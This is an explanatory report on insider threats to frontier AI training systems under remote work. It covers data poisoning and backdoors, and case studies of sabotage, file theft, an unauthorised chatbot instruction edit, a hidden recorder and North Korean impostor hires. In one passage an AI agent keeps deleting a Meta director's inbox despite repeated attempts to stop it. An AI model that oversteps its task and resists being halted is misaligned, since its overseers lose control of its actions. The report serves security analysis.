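# Remote work and insider risk to the systems that train frontier AI models

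## What is there to protect, and who can reach it from where?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build them by running training software for weeks or months in data centres full of specialised processors. The people who write and control that software rarely work near the processors. They connect over a network from a company office, a home, a vendor's premises or a hotel, and they increasingly delegate part of the work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks under an employee's account.

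Insider risk is the danger that someone with authorised access harms the organisation. The harm can be deliberate or careless, or it can be done by an outsider who has taken control of an employee's account. Banks, armies and ordinary software firms have faced this risk for decades. A frontier AI company is unusual because its most valuable product fits in a set of files, and the process that produces them is long and intricate enough for damage to go unnoticed.

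### The training pipeline

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that the training software repeatedly adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model. The training pipeline is the series of steps that produces the weights, and different people need access to different parts of it.

Data collection and filtering come first. The data consists of web crawls, licensed collections and commissioned text. Code downloads it and removes duplicates and unwanted material, mostly on ordinary servers with a lot of storage. Data engineers need to change the filters, researchers need to inspect what the filters let through, and outside vendors deliver some of the data.

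Pretraining, the expensive step, turns that data into a general model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The files at this stage are the prepared data, the training code, a configuration file with settings such as the data mix, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the software saves during training. Researchers choose the design and the settings. Infrastructure engineers keep thousands of processors working in step. When hardware fails at night, the engineer on call may have to restart the run from home, even if the company requires office attendance.

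Later training makes the general model useful. Some of this training uses example answers, but much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the better attempts. So the pipeline now contains task environments, scoring code and reward models (separate models trained to grade answers). The people who need access include researchers, software engineers and the subject experts who write tasks and examples.

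Evaluation staff then test the result, using question sets, scoring scripts and a running copy of the model. They need permission to query the model, which is much weaker than permission to read its weights. RAND makes the same point about most uses of a model. This matters for remote work because a company can let people query a model from anywhere without letting anyone download it. In the last step, storage administrators and deployment engineers look after the final weights, the logs and the records of which run produced what. Cluster and staff-account administrators can often reach every step, even though their work isn't part of any one step.

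Actual jobs cut across this division of labour. SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an advertisement for a research post at the former xAI, covers data acquisition, filtering, pretraining, later training, reward models and evaluation in a single role. The advertisement doesn't specify permissions, which the company may well grant piecemeal. But a person doing the job as described would have a legitimate reason to access nearly everything that determines how the model turns out.

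### Secrecy and integrity

If an engineer copies a checkpoint to a private drive and sells it, the company loses secrecy, but its own model still works as before. If the engineer instead edits a data filter so that planted documents get into pretraining, the model could learn to recommend unsafe code whenever a certain phrase appears. The model would then have lost its integrity, even though nothing had left the company. Planting such documents is called data poisoning, and hidden behaviour that a trigger activates is called a backdoor.

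*AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour, and argues that the subject gets too little attention. RAND's 2024 study is some evidence for this, since it acknowledges that integrity is important but covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights.

Remote work affects the risks of theft and sabotage differently. A thief has to get the model's weights out, and RAND put the size of frontier weights in the terabytes in 2024, expecting that size to make theft easier to notice or prevent. One terabyte takes more than four and a half days to upload from a home connection at 20 megabits per second, but only a little over two hours on a gigabit fibre line, so the size helps only if the company limits or monitors outgoing data. A saboteur can do damage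 by changing one line in a filter or a scoring rule. That change is only a few bytes, so any connection is fast enough to send it, and it enters the company's systems by the same route as legitimate work.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train, are harder to keep secret than model weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers and forbid copies anywhere else, but it can't confine an idea that forty people need to do their jobs. Companies have not always confined weights this way either. In *Security*, a talk by the co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops.

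RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), observes that an insight exists in several forms. A training recipe exists as code in a repository, a design document, a message thread and the memories of the people who wrote it, and each form is open to a different kind of theft. Insights range in length from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code, and an insight's value is not reliably linked to how hard it is to steal. Participants in the study's expert workshop thought that even the attention mechanism, the idea at the core of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

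Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight is useful only to a thief with processors, data and skilled engineers, who can then apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the stakes with the measured effect of better algorithms, which halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. When people work remotely, a developer can keep weights off their laptops by configuring its systems, but to keep insights out of their homes it would have to restrict what they discuss and read there.

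### One session, from the kitchen table to the cluster

A researcher working from home may want to change how a reinforcement-learning run scores the model's answers, then restart the run. Companies do not publish their exact arrangements, but a typical connection passes through seven links.

A remote worker's access starts at their laptop. If the employer owns and configures the laptop (a managed device), software can confirm that the company issued it, that its updates are current and that its disk encryption is on. The company has to trust that the room is secure. Other people may read the screen or pick up the laptop, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both among the weaknesses of homes, coworking spaces and travel.

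Next, the sign-in service checks a password and usually a second proof, such as a physical security key, then issues a token, a digital pass that lasts for several hours. These checks show that someone has the right credentials, but the company must still trust that this is the person it hired and that no malicious program on the laptop copies the token afterwards.

The laptop uses the token to reach the network gateway, which controls access to the company's internal systems. The gateway can check the token, the laptop's certificate and the network address of the connection. If the address is in Oakland, the connection comes out there, but the person typing may be elsewhere, operating the laptop by remote control.

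The gateway leads to a development machine, a server that holds the researcher's working copy of the code. The company can observe work better here than anywhere else in the chain, because it can record commands, limit which files each account may open and keep a history of every edit. But it must trust the outside software packages that the code uses and whatever acts under the researcher's account. If a coding agent makes an edit, the log may show only the researcher's name.

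The researcher then submits the job to a scheduler, the program that allocates processors among teams. The scheduler can check whether this account may use this many processors for this project, but not whether the new scoring rule does what its author claims. The processors only report hardware faults and execute the instructions they receive, and the arithmetic that trains a backdoor into a model looks much like the arithmetic that trains it to be polite.

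Finally, the run writes checkpoints to storage. The storage system can control who reads and writes them and log each access. It can also compute a checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A matching checksum means nobody altered the checkpoint after the run saved it, but someone could still have tampered with the run itself.

If the researcher works in the company's office instead, the gateway may treat the connection as more trustworthy, colleagues and guards can see who is at the keyboard, and family members are no longer nearby. Nothing changes from the development machine onwards, because the cluster is still far away. Thiergart considered putting engineers and data centres in the same place but thought it would be extremely hard, since none of the engineers wants to move to the desert. Almost everyone who trains a frontier model is therefore remote from the machines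 that train it. Working from home changes the first few links in the chain of access, where the company establishes who is acting and who is watching. Those links matter most for secrecy, but integrity is most vulnerable further along the chain, where working in an office does little to protect it.

### Kinds of insider, and the workforce they hide in

A malicious insider obtained access honestly but uses it to do harm, out of greed, grievance or conviction, or because an outsider pays. A careless insider causes harm unintentionally, for example by leaving a password in shared code or talking too freely at a conference. Sometimes an outsider takes over an employee's account or laptop, possibly without the employee's knowledge. A planted insider sought the job in order to do harm, perhaps under a false name. Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. For example, an employee who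 gives in to blackmail is partly malicious and partly under someone else's control.

These distinctions matter because each kind of threat defeats a different check. Stronger sign-in helps against stolen passwords but not against a malicious employee with valid credentials. Vetting at hiring may catch a plant, but it cannot detect a grievance that develops later. RAND's scale of attackers puts insiders in the same class as cybercrime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

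Of the ways an insight could be lost, the 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about those involving people, including employees who let things slip in conversation. Their ranking covers theft, not threats to integrity, since loose talk cannot by itself sabotage a training run.

These insiders can be anywhere in a distributed workforce, meaning staff and contractors who do not all work from one controlled site. The largest group is probably home and hybrid staff. Staff in other countries connect in similar ways but under different laws, and often while colleagues at headquarters are asleep. Contractors and data vendors may use equipment that the AI company neither owns nor inspects, and what they deliver can be used in training even if they never sign in to the cluster. Staff who travel take their access with them through airports, hotels and conference halls.

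The newest group is AI agents. An agent acting under an employee's permissions can do much of what the employee can do, faster, and its mistakes appear in the records as the employee's. The America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, recounts an incident involving Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. An agent she was running began deleting her email inbox and continued despite repeated attempts to stop it, until she ran to her desktop computer and shut it down there. An inbox is very different from a training cluster, but the agent needed only her permission to act, and she had to be physically at the machine to stop it.

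Thiergart argues that companies should treat AI systems inside a data centre as a new type of insider threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a more ordinary risk, that a coding assistant with broad access to the company's code may show employees material they aren't permitted to see. This second risk seems to me at least as likely in daily work.

### Office and home at five companies

Attendance rules are the only part of this that companies publish, mostly in job advertisements. They show where people work, but not which systems each person can reach from home.

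Anthropic's office attendance rule is fairly loose. According to its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, as of November 2026 most staff are in the San Francisco Bay Area and come to the office regularly, while some live further away and come in for one week a month. This is consistent with its job advertisements, in which Anthropic expects all staff to spend at least 25% of their time in an office, and more in some roles. The company can also send staff home at short notice. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home*, reported that the company told San Francisco employees to stay home for two days in August 2026 after its security contractor warned that the guards might strike. The guards' union said it knew of no strike. How much training work employees did from home on those days is not public.

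OpenAI asks for more office time but makes exceptions. Its advertisement for a reinforcement-learning research post in San Francisco specifies three office days a week. Its advertisement for *Researcher, Alignment Science* specifies the same but invites exceptional remote candidates to apply. The person hired will train and evaluate models and help build new techniques into the company's training work, so OpenAI is willing, at least in principle, to let someone do hands-on model training remotely.

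The public record is vaguer for Google DeepMind, which describes a flexible mix of office and remote working in an article on its website but doesn't give a number of days. Tech.co's *Google Follows Microsoft with Harsher Remote Work Restrictions* reported in 2025 that its parent company, Google, required at least three office days a week and was tightening a separate allowance for working from other places. BambooHR's *Remote work dreams fade as Google mandates office return* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that some teams had asked remote employees living near an office to come back three days a week. Neither company's statements make clear whether DeepMind's researchers follow Google's general rule or one of their own.

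xAI is the strictest of the five about desks. The company is now part of SpaceX and has changed its name repeatedly; Elon Musk announced the latest one, SpaceXSI, in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). xAI's *Build AI that advances humanity* gives priority to in-person work at offices in Palo Alto, Seattle, Tennessee and London. The London recruitment page of SpaceXSI specifies five office days a week, with occasional days at home and, in rare cases, fully remote work for exceptional candidates. The London teams build infrastructure for Colossus, the company's training cluster in Tennessee, and some of them shift their hours to overlap with Palo Alto. They can have perfect attendance and still be an ocean away from the machines.

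The five-day rule also doesn't cover some people whose work is used to train the models. In May 2026 the job board Inference Jobs listed xAI's engineering posts as on-site, its tutors as remote within the United States, and a specialist in reinforcement-learning environments as remote worldwide. Such a specialist may never receive an account on the cluster, but the model learns from the environments, so their work can affect the model's integrity even where secrets are well guarded.

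Meta's working arrangement is the hardest to determine. *TikTok Tells U.S. Employees to Return to Office 5 Days a Week* (Davis, 2026) lists Instagram, which Meta owns, among the companies that had already required five days in the office. Instagram's rule is weak evidence about Meta Superintelligence Labs, and how the lab divides its work between office and home remains unclear.

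## What have insiders at AI companies done, and where were they when they did it?

Attendance rules set out only where staff ought to be, but company statements and legal filings describe what a handful of employees did and, less often, where they did it. The public cases come from ByteDance, xAI, Google and OpenAI. Nobody has accused any of these insiders of getting hired under a false name, as North Korean remote workers do. Most of them used, or allegedly used, access that came with their jobs.

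### ByteDance's intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with colleagues' model training. This is the closest publicly known case to sabotage of a frontier training run. Outsiders learned of it only through rumours in Chinese chat groups, which by mid-October claimed that the intern had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. On 19 October, ByteDance confirmed that an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with training jobs for the team's research project. It denied any effect on its commercial products or its large language models, and called the rumoured figures seriously exaggerated.

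The two figures are at least consistent. If a processor rents for about $2 an hour, 8,000 of them would cost roughly $23 million over the two months the sabotage reportedly lasted. ByteDance itself demanded far less. In November 2024, Chinese media reported that it had sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. At the same price, that would rent about 380 processors for two months. The claim is the closest thing to an official figure, but it's a poor measure of the loss because a company may ask only for what it can prove. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

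Most of the detail about method comes from an anonymous account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, whose writers said they were affected colleagues. According to them and Chinese press reports, the intern exploited the fact that opening a shared model file could also run code hidden in it. He allegedly altered training software his colleagues used, so that their jobs stopped without warning or gave nonsensical results. The writers also alleged that he attended the meetings where the team tried to find the cause, then adjusted his code in response. ByteDance's statement confirmed none of these details. The intern reportedly denied being the attacker and blamed someone else.

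If the claim about the meetings is true, it matters more than the technique. Training jobs often fail for innocent reasons, so a team whose results go wrong will look for a bug before it suspects sabotage, and here the saboteur would have been helping with the search. The intern was also a successful researcher. In December 2024, a paper on image generation, with him as first author and ByteDance researchers among his co-authors, won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

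ByteDance has not said where he worked. Interns usually work in the office, and the story about the meetings suggests that colleagues dealt with him often, in person or remotely. His method would have worked from anywhere with a connection to the cluster.

### An unapproved edit at xAI

A smaller case of tampering at xAI affected a finished model instead of a training run. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the company's chatbot Grok on the social network X. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI confirmed the next day that the edit was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed the usual code review.

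xAI named neither the person nor the place. It did give a time, about 3:15 in the morning in California. The hour hints at someone working from home or in another time zone, but an engineer staying late in Palo Alto would fit just as well.

Users noticed within hours because the result appeared in public replies, and xAI could undo the change by restoring the old text. The effect of an edit to training data may not show for months, and by then it is part of the weights, so restoring the old data would not remove it.

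### Linwei Ding's files

The best-documented theft is Linwei Ding's, because it went to trial. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google gave access to the most sensitive documents only to employees whose duties related to them, including Ding.

On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied material from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them over Google's network. Prosecutors alleged that this method helped him avoid immediate detection. By 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. The files described Google's AI chips, the network hardware that connects them and the software that makes thousands of the chips work as one machine.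 In the terms used here, he took insights, and the trade secrets in the indictment include no model weights.

The Wire China, a business magazine that followed the trial, reported that Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 documents over three months. He was living in California that summer, so about half of the roughly 1,200 documents in the case left Google while he was near its offices and working an ordinary job there. He then spent almost five months in China (29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023), where he joined investor meetings for Rongshu, a start-up that had offered him the post of chief technology officer. He kept uploading on and off during and after this period. The indictment does not specify whether he made any of the uploads from China, or whether he made the early ones from the office or from home.

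In August 2022, according to The Wire China, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell the company's software group about Google's internal library, and then asked whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that once a person had left the job, the rules covered the documents but not the knowledge. He still worked at Google, but he had identified the problem with protecting insights, which is that nobody can make a departing engineer hand back what he remembers.

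Ding got past Google's security measures for a year and a half, even though the company was not careless by ordinary standards. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment lists guards, cameras, badge readers, a unique identity for every device, two-factor sign-in and a system that monitored and logged certain data transfers. Google also restricted network access for employees who travelled to China.

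Google's security staff first noticed Ding in December 2023. On Saturday, 2 December, he was in China again and uploaded more files, 66 according to The Wire China, this time to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that he might be planning to change jobs and take colleagues with him. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December at 9 a.m. in California, which was 1 a.m. the next day in China. Fuller testified that Ding did not seem to be in the office. The room was very dark, and Ding was putting on his glasses as the call began.

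Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He swore in an affidavit that he had deleted everything, and Fuller closed the case. Six days later Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January, and on 26 December he resigned.

He was caught because he had pitched his own start-up, Zhisuan, to investors at a conference in Beijing on 24 November. Someone tipped off Google about the pitch on 29 December. Google suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched the history of his network activity, which showed all the uploads back to May 2022. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but its systems caught only the last, small batch, within six days. The main theft went unnoticed in Google's logs for nineteen months, and the company's investigator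 had interviewed him three weeks before anyone looked that far back.

### Ding's badge

On the same day, Google's investigators watched the camera footage from the entrance to Ding's building. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, it showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, the last being the day of the video call, while Ding was in China. That employee told Google that Ding had asked for the favour so that he would appear to be working from the office. This remains an allegation, although it rests on video and the other employee's account.

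Those dates were a Monday, a Wednesday and a Friday, a plausible schedule for an employee expected in the office three days a week. The scans were most likely meant to satisfy an attendance check. But Google also used badge records for security, collecting badge times, network addresses and sign-in logs in one database. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another, the system was supposed to raise an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team.

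By that logic, the scans should have made Ding more conspicuous, because the signal is meant to catch mismatches like a badge scan in California and a connection from China. Perhaps he did not sign in on those three days, or his connection appeared to come from the United States, or the system raised the signal and nobody acted on it. The reason isn't clear from the indictment. Investigators learned the truth about the badge from the video, which they watched because of a tip about something else.

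A guard who compared faces with badges would have stopped the scans, and that might have exposed Ding's absence in December 2023. But Ding had taken most of the files more than a year earlier, and the badge had nothing to do with how he took them.

### What the courts made of it

A jury found Ding guilty on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge wrote in his ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*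 (2026), that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. The US State Department later sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

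The courts have established that he stole the files but not that a competitor ever used them, so it is harder to say how much harm he did. His lawyers argued that the files were personal notes to help him remember his work. The Wire China notes that prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the trade secrets to anyone. However, prosecutors showed that he downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and that he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

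### xAI's suit against an engineer

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped train Grok and had accepted a job at OpenAI. The complaint, filed in a federal court in California, alleges that on 25 July he copied confidential files from his company laptop to his own storage. He resigned three days later. The complaint also accuses him of renaming and compressing files and deleting his browser history to hide the copying. xAI alleges that it discovered the copying on 11 August, when staff reviewed logs from software meant to detect data leaving the company, and that Li later admitted taking files.

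That is seventeen days from act to discovery, compared with nineteen months at Google. Resignation is an obvious time to check someone's logs, and Li resigned within the week, whereas Ding stayed for a year and a half, so the shorter gap doesn't show that xAI monitored its staff better. In early September a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order keeps things as they are until the court can hear both sides, and it isn't a finding that the allegations are true.

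It isn't clear from public accounts of the complaint whether Li was in an office or at home when he copied the files. His location makes little difference for this method, because a company laptop can send files to a private account from either place.

xAI made a related allegation that September, when it sued OpenAI itself. It claimed that another departing engineer had moved source code from a work laptop to a personal device with AirDrop, Apple's short-range wireless link. Such a transfer goes straight from one device to the other without touching the company's network, so only software on the laptop could record it. The two devices have to be within a few metres of each other, which is as easy to arrange at a desk in the office as on a sofa. OpenAI denied any interest in other companies' secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI, while leaving xAI free to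 amend it.

### The recorder behind the television

In the newest case, staff at OpenAI's San Francisco offices found a thumb-sized audio recorder on or about 30 September 2026. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, where no remote employee could have put it without help. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company since July 2025, put it there two days earlier. He has pleaded not guilty.

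Alfozan worked on a product team and had no authority to use the room, which only executives and their assistants could book, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Meetings there often covered proprietary research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments. Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026), citing the FBI's affidavit, reports that he allegedly started about six weeks beforehand by asking an AI agent for OpenAI staff which meeting rooms held six or more people, which hosted high-level meetings, and where external partners would usually meet.

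Any new employee might ask the same questions, and a receptionist would probably have answered them. But a receptionist, unlike the agent, might have wondered why he wanted to know. The agent kept a record of the queries, which the FBI could read later. It is not public whether the queries worried anyone at OpenAI before the recorder was found.

According to the affidavit, someone also used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to ask for help building a recorder between 24 and 30 September. Prosecutors have not charged her. The account was outside OpenAI's internal systems, so the company's monitoring of its staff would not ordinarily have covered it.

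OpenAI had no camera in the conference room when someone installed the device, but footage from elsewhere in the offices placed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. On the 28th he was there from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. After the device was found, OpenAI worked with the FBI, and by 5 October the room had a camera. Gioino writes that it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television that day. He also left a bag in a printer room, where security staff found his wallet, his identity card and a second recording board, which they removed. After collecting the bag, he complained in writing that someone had stolen cash, a credit card and several other belongings, but the list quoted from his message doesn't include a recording board.

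FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The later steps leave the central questions open:

- He faces one count of intercepting private conversations, with a maximum of five years in prison, and no espionage charge. As Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reported, Judge Chhabria, who also tried Ding, set the trial for 20 January 2027.
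- Nobody has shown that the device recorded anything. According to Gioino, the FBI agent wrote that no files on a copy of its memory card "could be recovered or decrypted". OpenAI has found no proof that Alfozan took source code or customer data.
- Prosecutors allege that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought his wife's ticket out of the country, as CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported. His lawyer answers that the official is her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem.
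- On 24 November a magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, over the prosecutors' objection that he might flee. The defence motion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), stated that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over.

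If the allegation is true, office work provided both the opportunity and most of the evidence. When a company's leaders meet in one room, a single microphone can pick up a great deal, which is a literal example of the overheard conversation that worried participants in the RAND workshop. The building also had corridor cameras and staff who could find a strange object. An executive who takes the same meeting from a spare bedroom has neither safeguard, but a colleague with a grudge can't enter that bedroom ten times in a month.

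### The cases side by side

The table splits Ding's uploads in two, because Google discovered them in different ways.

| Case | Act | Place | First sign | Time to discovery | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Interference with colleagues' training jobs | Not public | Reportedly, failing jobs and odd results | Reportedly about two months | Company confirms interference; intern reportedly denies it; scale disputed |
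| xAI, May 2025 | Unapproved edit to Grok's instructions | Not public | Users saw strange replies | Hours | Company confirms; person unnamed |
| Google (Ding), 2022–23 | Upload of more than 1,000 files | California at first; later uploads unclear | Tip about a talk in Beijing | Nineteen months | Theft convictions; appeal pending |
| Google (Ding), December 2023 | Upload of 66 files | China | Security staff noticed the upload | Six days at most | Ding admitted the upload to Google |
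| xAI (Li), July 2025 | Copying of files before resigning | Not public | Review of security logs | Seventeen days | Alleged in a civil suit |
| OpenAI (Alfozan), September 2026 | Recorder hidden in a conference room | San Francisco office | Staff found the device | About two days | Criminal charge; not-guilty plea |

The table can't show whether remote work makes insider incidents more or less likely. Only two of the five people's locations at the time are public. Even if all five were, we couldn't calculate rates without knowing how many staff with sensitive access work from home, and no company publishes that number. For example, finding that four in five insiders were in the office would mean little at a company where nine in ten employees work there.

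The way these cases were selected is a bigger problem than their small number. An incident becomes public only when someone notices it and then a prosecutor files charges, a company sues, users see the damage or rumours force a reply. ByteDance stayed silent for about two months after it dismissed its intern. The count misses offenders whose companies deal with them quietly and insiders whom nobody catches. The number of uncaught saboteurs could be large, since successful sabotage can look like an experiment that didn't work. The discovery times are biased too, because they cover only the cases that somebody discovered.

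A single well-documented case can still refute a general claim, and Ding's first summer of uploads refutes the claim that an employee who lives near the office and works there is safe. The badge scans show that an attendance record can be false, and the December upload shows that an employee in a restricted country could still move files out of Google's network. If the jury convicts Alfozan, his case would add an example of someone who at least tried to record private conversations and had to be in the office to try.

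The evidence of Ding's main theft, the alleged copying at xAI and the queries to OpenAI's agent was in logs that the employer already held, and those logs would have looked much the same wherever the employee was working. The cases differed in whether anyone had a reason to read the logs. If xAI's account is right, a resignation gave it a reason within days, while Google had none until it received a tip from a stranger.

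The public record on sabotage of training is even thinner, consisting of one case involving an intern. The scale of the sabotage is disputed, the description of the method comes from anonymous colleagues, and nobody has disclosed where the intern was at the time.

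## How do outsiders get inside through remote hiring and contractors?

Linwei Ding, Xuechen Li and Abdulrahman Alfozan all worked under their own names. An outsider who wants the same access can apply for a job under a false name, or can pay or hack someone who already has access, often at a supplier. North Korea has workers apply under false names on an industrial scale. There is no public record of a frontier AI company hiring one of these workers, but at least two security incidents at AI companies in 2026 began with their vendors.

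### A fraudulent hire, step by step

According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), the North Korean government directs thousands of skilled workers who get remote jobs at Western companies by posing as someone else, often a real person. The scheme described in the U.S. Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* relied on the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans and reached more than 100 companies.

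A fake applicant also needs a work history. *The North Korean on your payroll*, published by Okta, which sells sign-in software, follows two such applicants. One, whom Okta calls EM, had a GitHub account with contributions that seemed to go back to 2011, but EM had made the earliest of them in December 2024 and apparently forged most of the dates. The other, JJ, took the name on a real person's LinkedIn profile and presented the profile as his own. If a recruiter had called the employer listed on that profile, the employer would have confirmed that someone with that name had worked there.

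*North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the risk-intelligence firm Nisos interviewed a suspected impostor who had applied for a job there in June 2025 as an AI architect from Florida. The candidate's eyes moved across the screen as if reading, and Nisos concluded that an AI tool was supplying the answers. To confirm this, the interviewers asked how a hurricane they had made up had affected the candidate's home, and the candidate reported minor rain and wind.

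Other applicants send a stand-in. The FBI has seen North Korean teams hire freelancers from South Asia and West Africa to attend interviews, and pay Americans to appear on camera, take drug tests and submit fingerprints. The United States and ten allies (listed in The Straits Times' *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers*, 2026) issued a joint warning on 31 July 2026. The warning, published by the FBI as *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), adds that some stand-ins now meet employers in person. Okta suspects the most successful candidates it studied are brokers, who get a job and hand it to someone else.

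The employer posts a laptop to an address in the expected country, where an accomplice plugs it in and keeps it online. A home or office that hosts several such machines is called a laptop farm. Nisos sent its candidate a rigged laptop and, through the camera, saw a closet stacked with computers. The farm's network had roughly 40 devices, about 20 of them in use, and the people behind them held jobs at several companies at once. They used PiKVM, a small device that plugs into a computer's video and USB ports and lets someone control it from far away. Because it acts as an ordinary screen and keyboard, there may be no remote-control program on the laptop for security software to find.

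Laptop farms seem to be getting smaller. The FBI reports that the teams now spread their laptops over more homes so that one raid does less damage. When agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026, they seized 187 computers, an average of fewer than five per home.

Once connected, the impostor often does the job. The FBI describes some who subcontract it, paying freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to complete their assignments. A single employee account can then involve a candidate, a host, a North Korean supervisor and a programmer who has never heard of the employer. If that account belonged to someone on a training team, the edit history of the training code would list changes under the name of a person who had never seen the code.

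The North Korean government keeps an estimated 85–90% of what its IT workers earn. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians it accuses of each laundering about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for a North Korean company (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). Six of the workers on the same sanctions list had together earned at least $750,000 since 2025.

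Although the main aim is to earn wages, the FBI writes that these workers "almost always exfiltrate data", because most of them must record their screens to prove to their supervisors that they are working. The recording is made on the worker's own computer, which may be several connections away from the employer's laptop, so the employer's monitoring software has no file transfer to detect. At an AI company, even a worker with no interest in AI could send months of design documents and training code to a North Korean government team this way. Model weights would not leak this way, because they amount to terabytes of numbers, too much to capture in a screen recording.

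Some workers turn to extortion when their employer dismisses them. According to the FBI advisory summarised in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026), they have demanded money for stolen data, threatened former managers and sent paid helpers to intimidate companies in person.

### Many employers, short jobs

The case Otto reports is the largest of the 2026 cases described here to reach court so far. Prosecutors charged 14 people, including two Americans and ten people in China, over remote jobs at more than 70 US companies that brought in about $3 million between 2019 and 2025. The victims were in 17 states and included cybersecurity businesses, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026), so knowing about the threat is not enough to keep it out. The Justice Department did not tell Greig whether the Texas searches were part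 of the same case.

Three million dollars from 70 employers averages about $43,000 each. The earlier scheme with 80 stolen identities made more than $5 million from more than 100 companies, or around $50,000 each. Jobs offered to impostors in another 2025 case paid $120,000 to $190,000 a year, so these averages equal only three to five months' pay. A few placements may have lasted much longer, but most were probably short. That is less reassuring for an AI company than for a bank, because a few months can cover an entire pretraining run.

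John Allen Kurrle Jr., a defence contractor with a top secret clearance, let others apply for work in his name. Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*, reports at least 88 applications and nine job offers between June and October 2025, or about one offer for every ten applications. The longest job lasted about three weeks and paid $4,800. Kurrle pleaded guilty in October 2026, but says he did not know at the time that North Koreans were involved.

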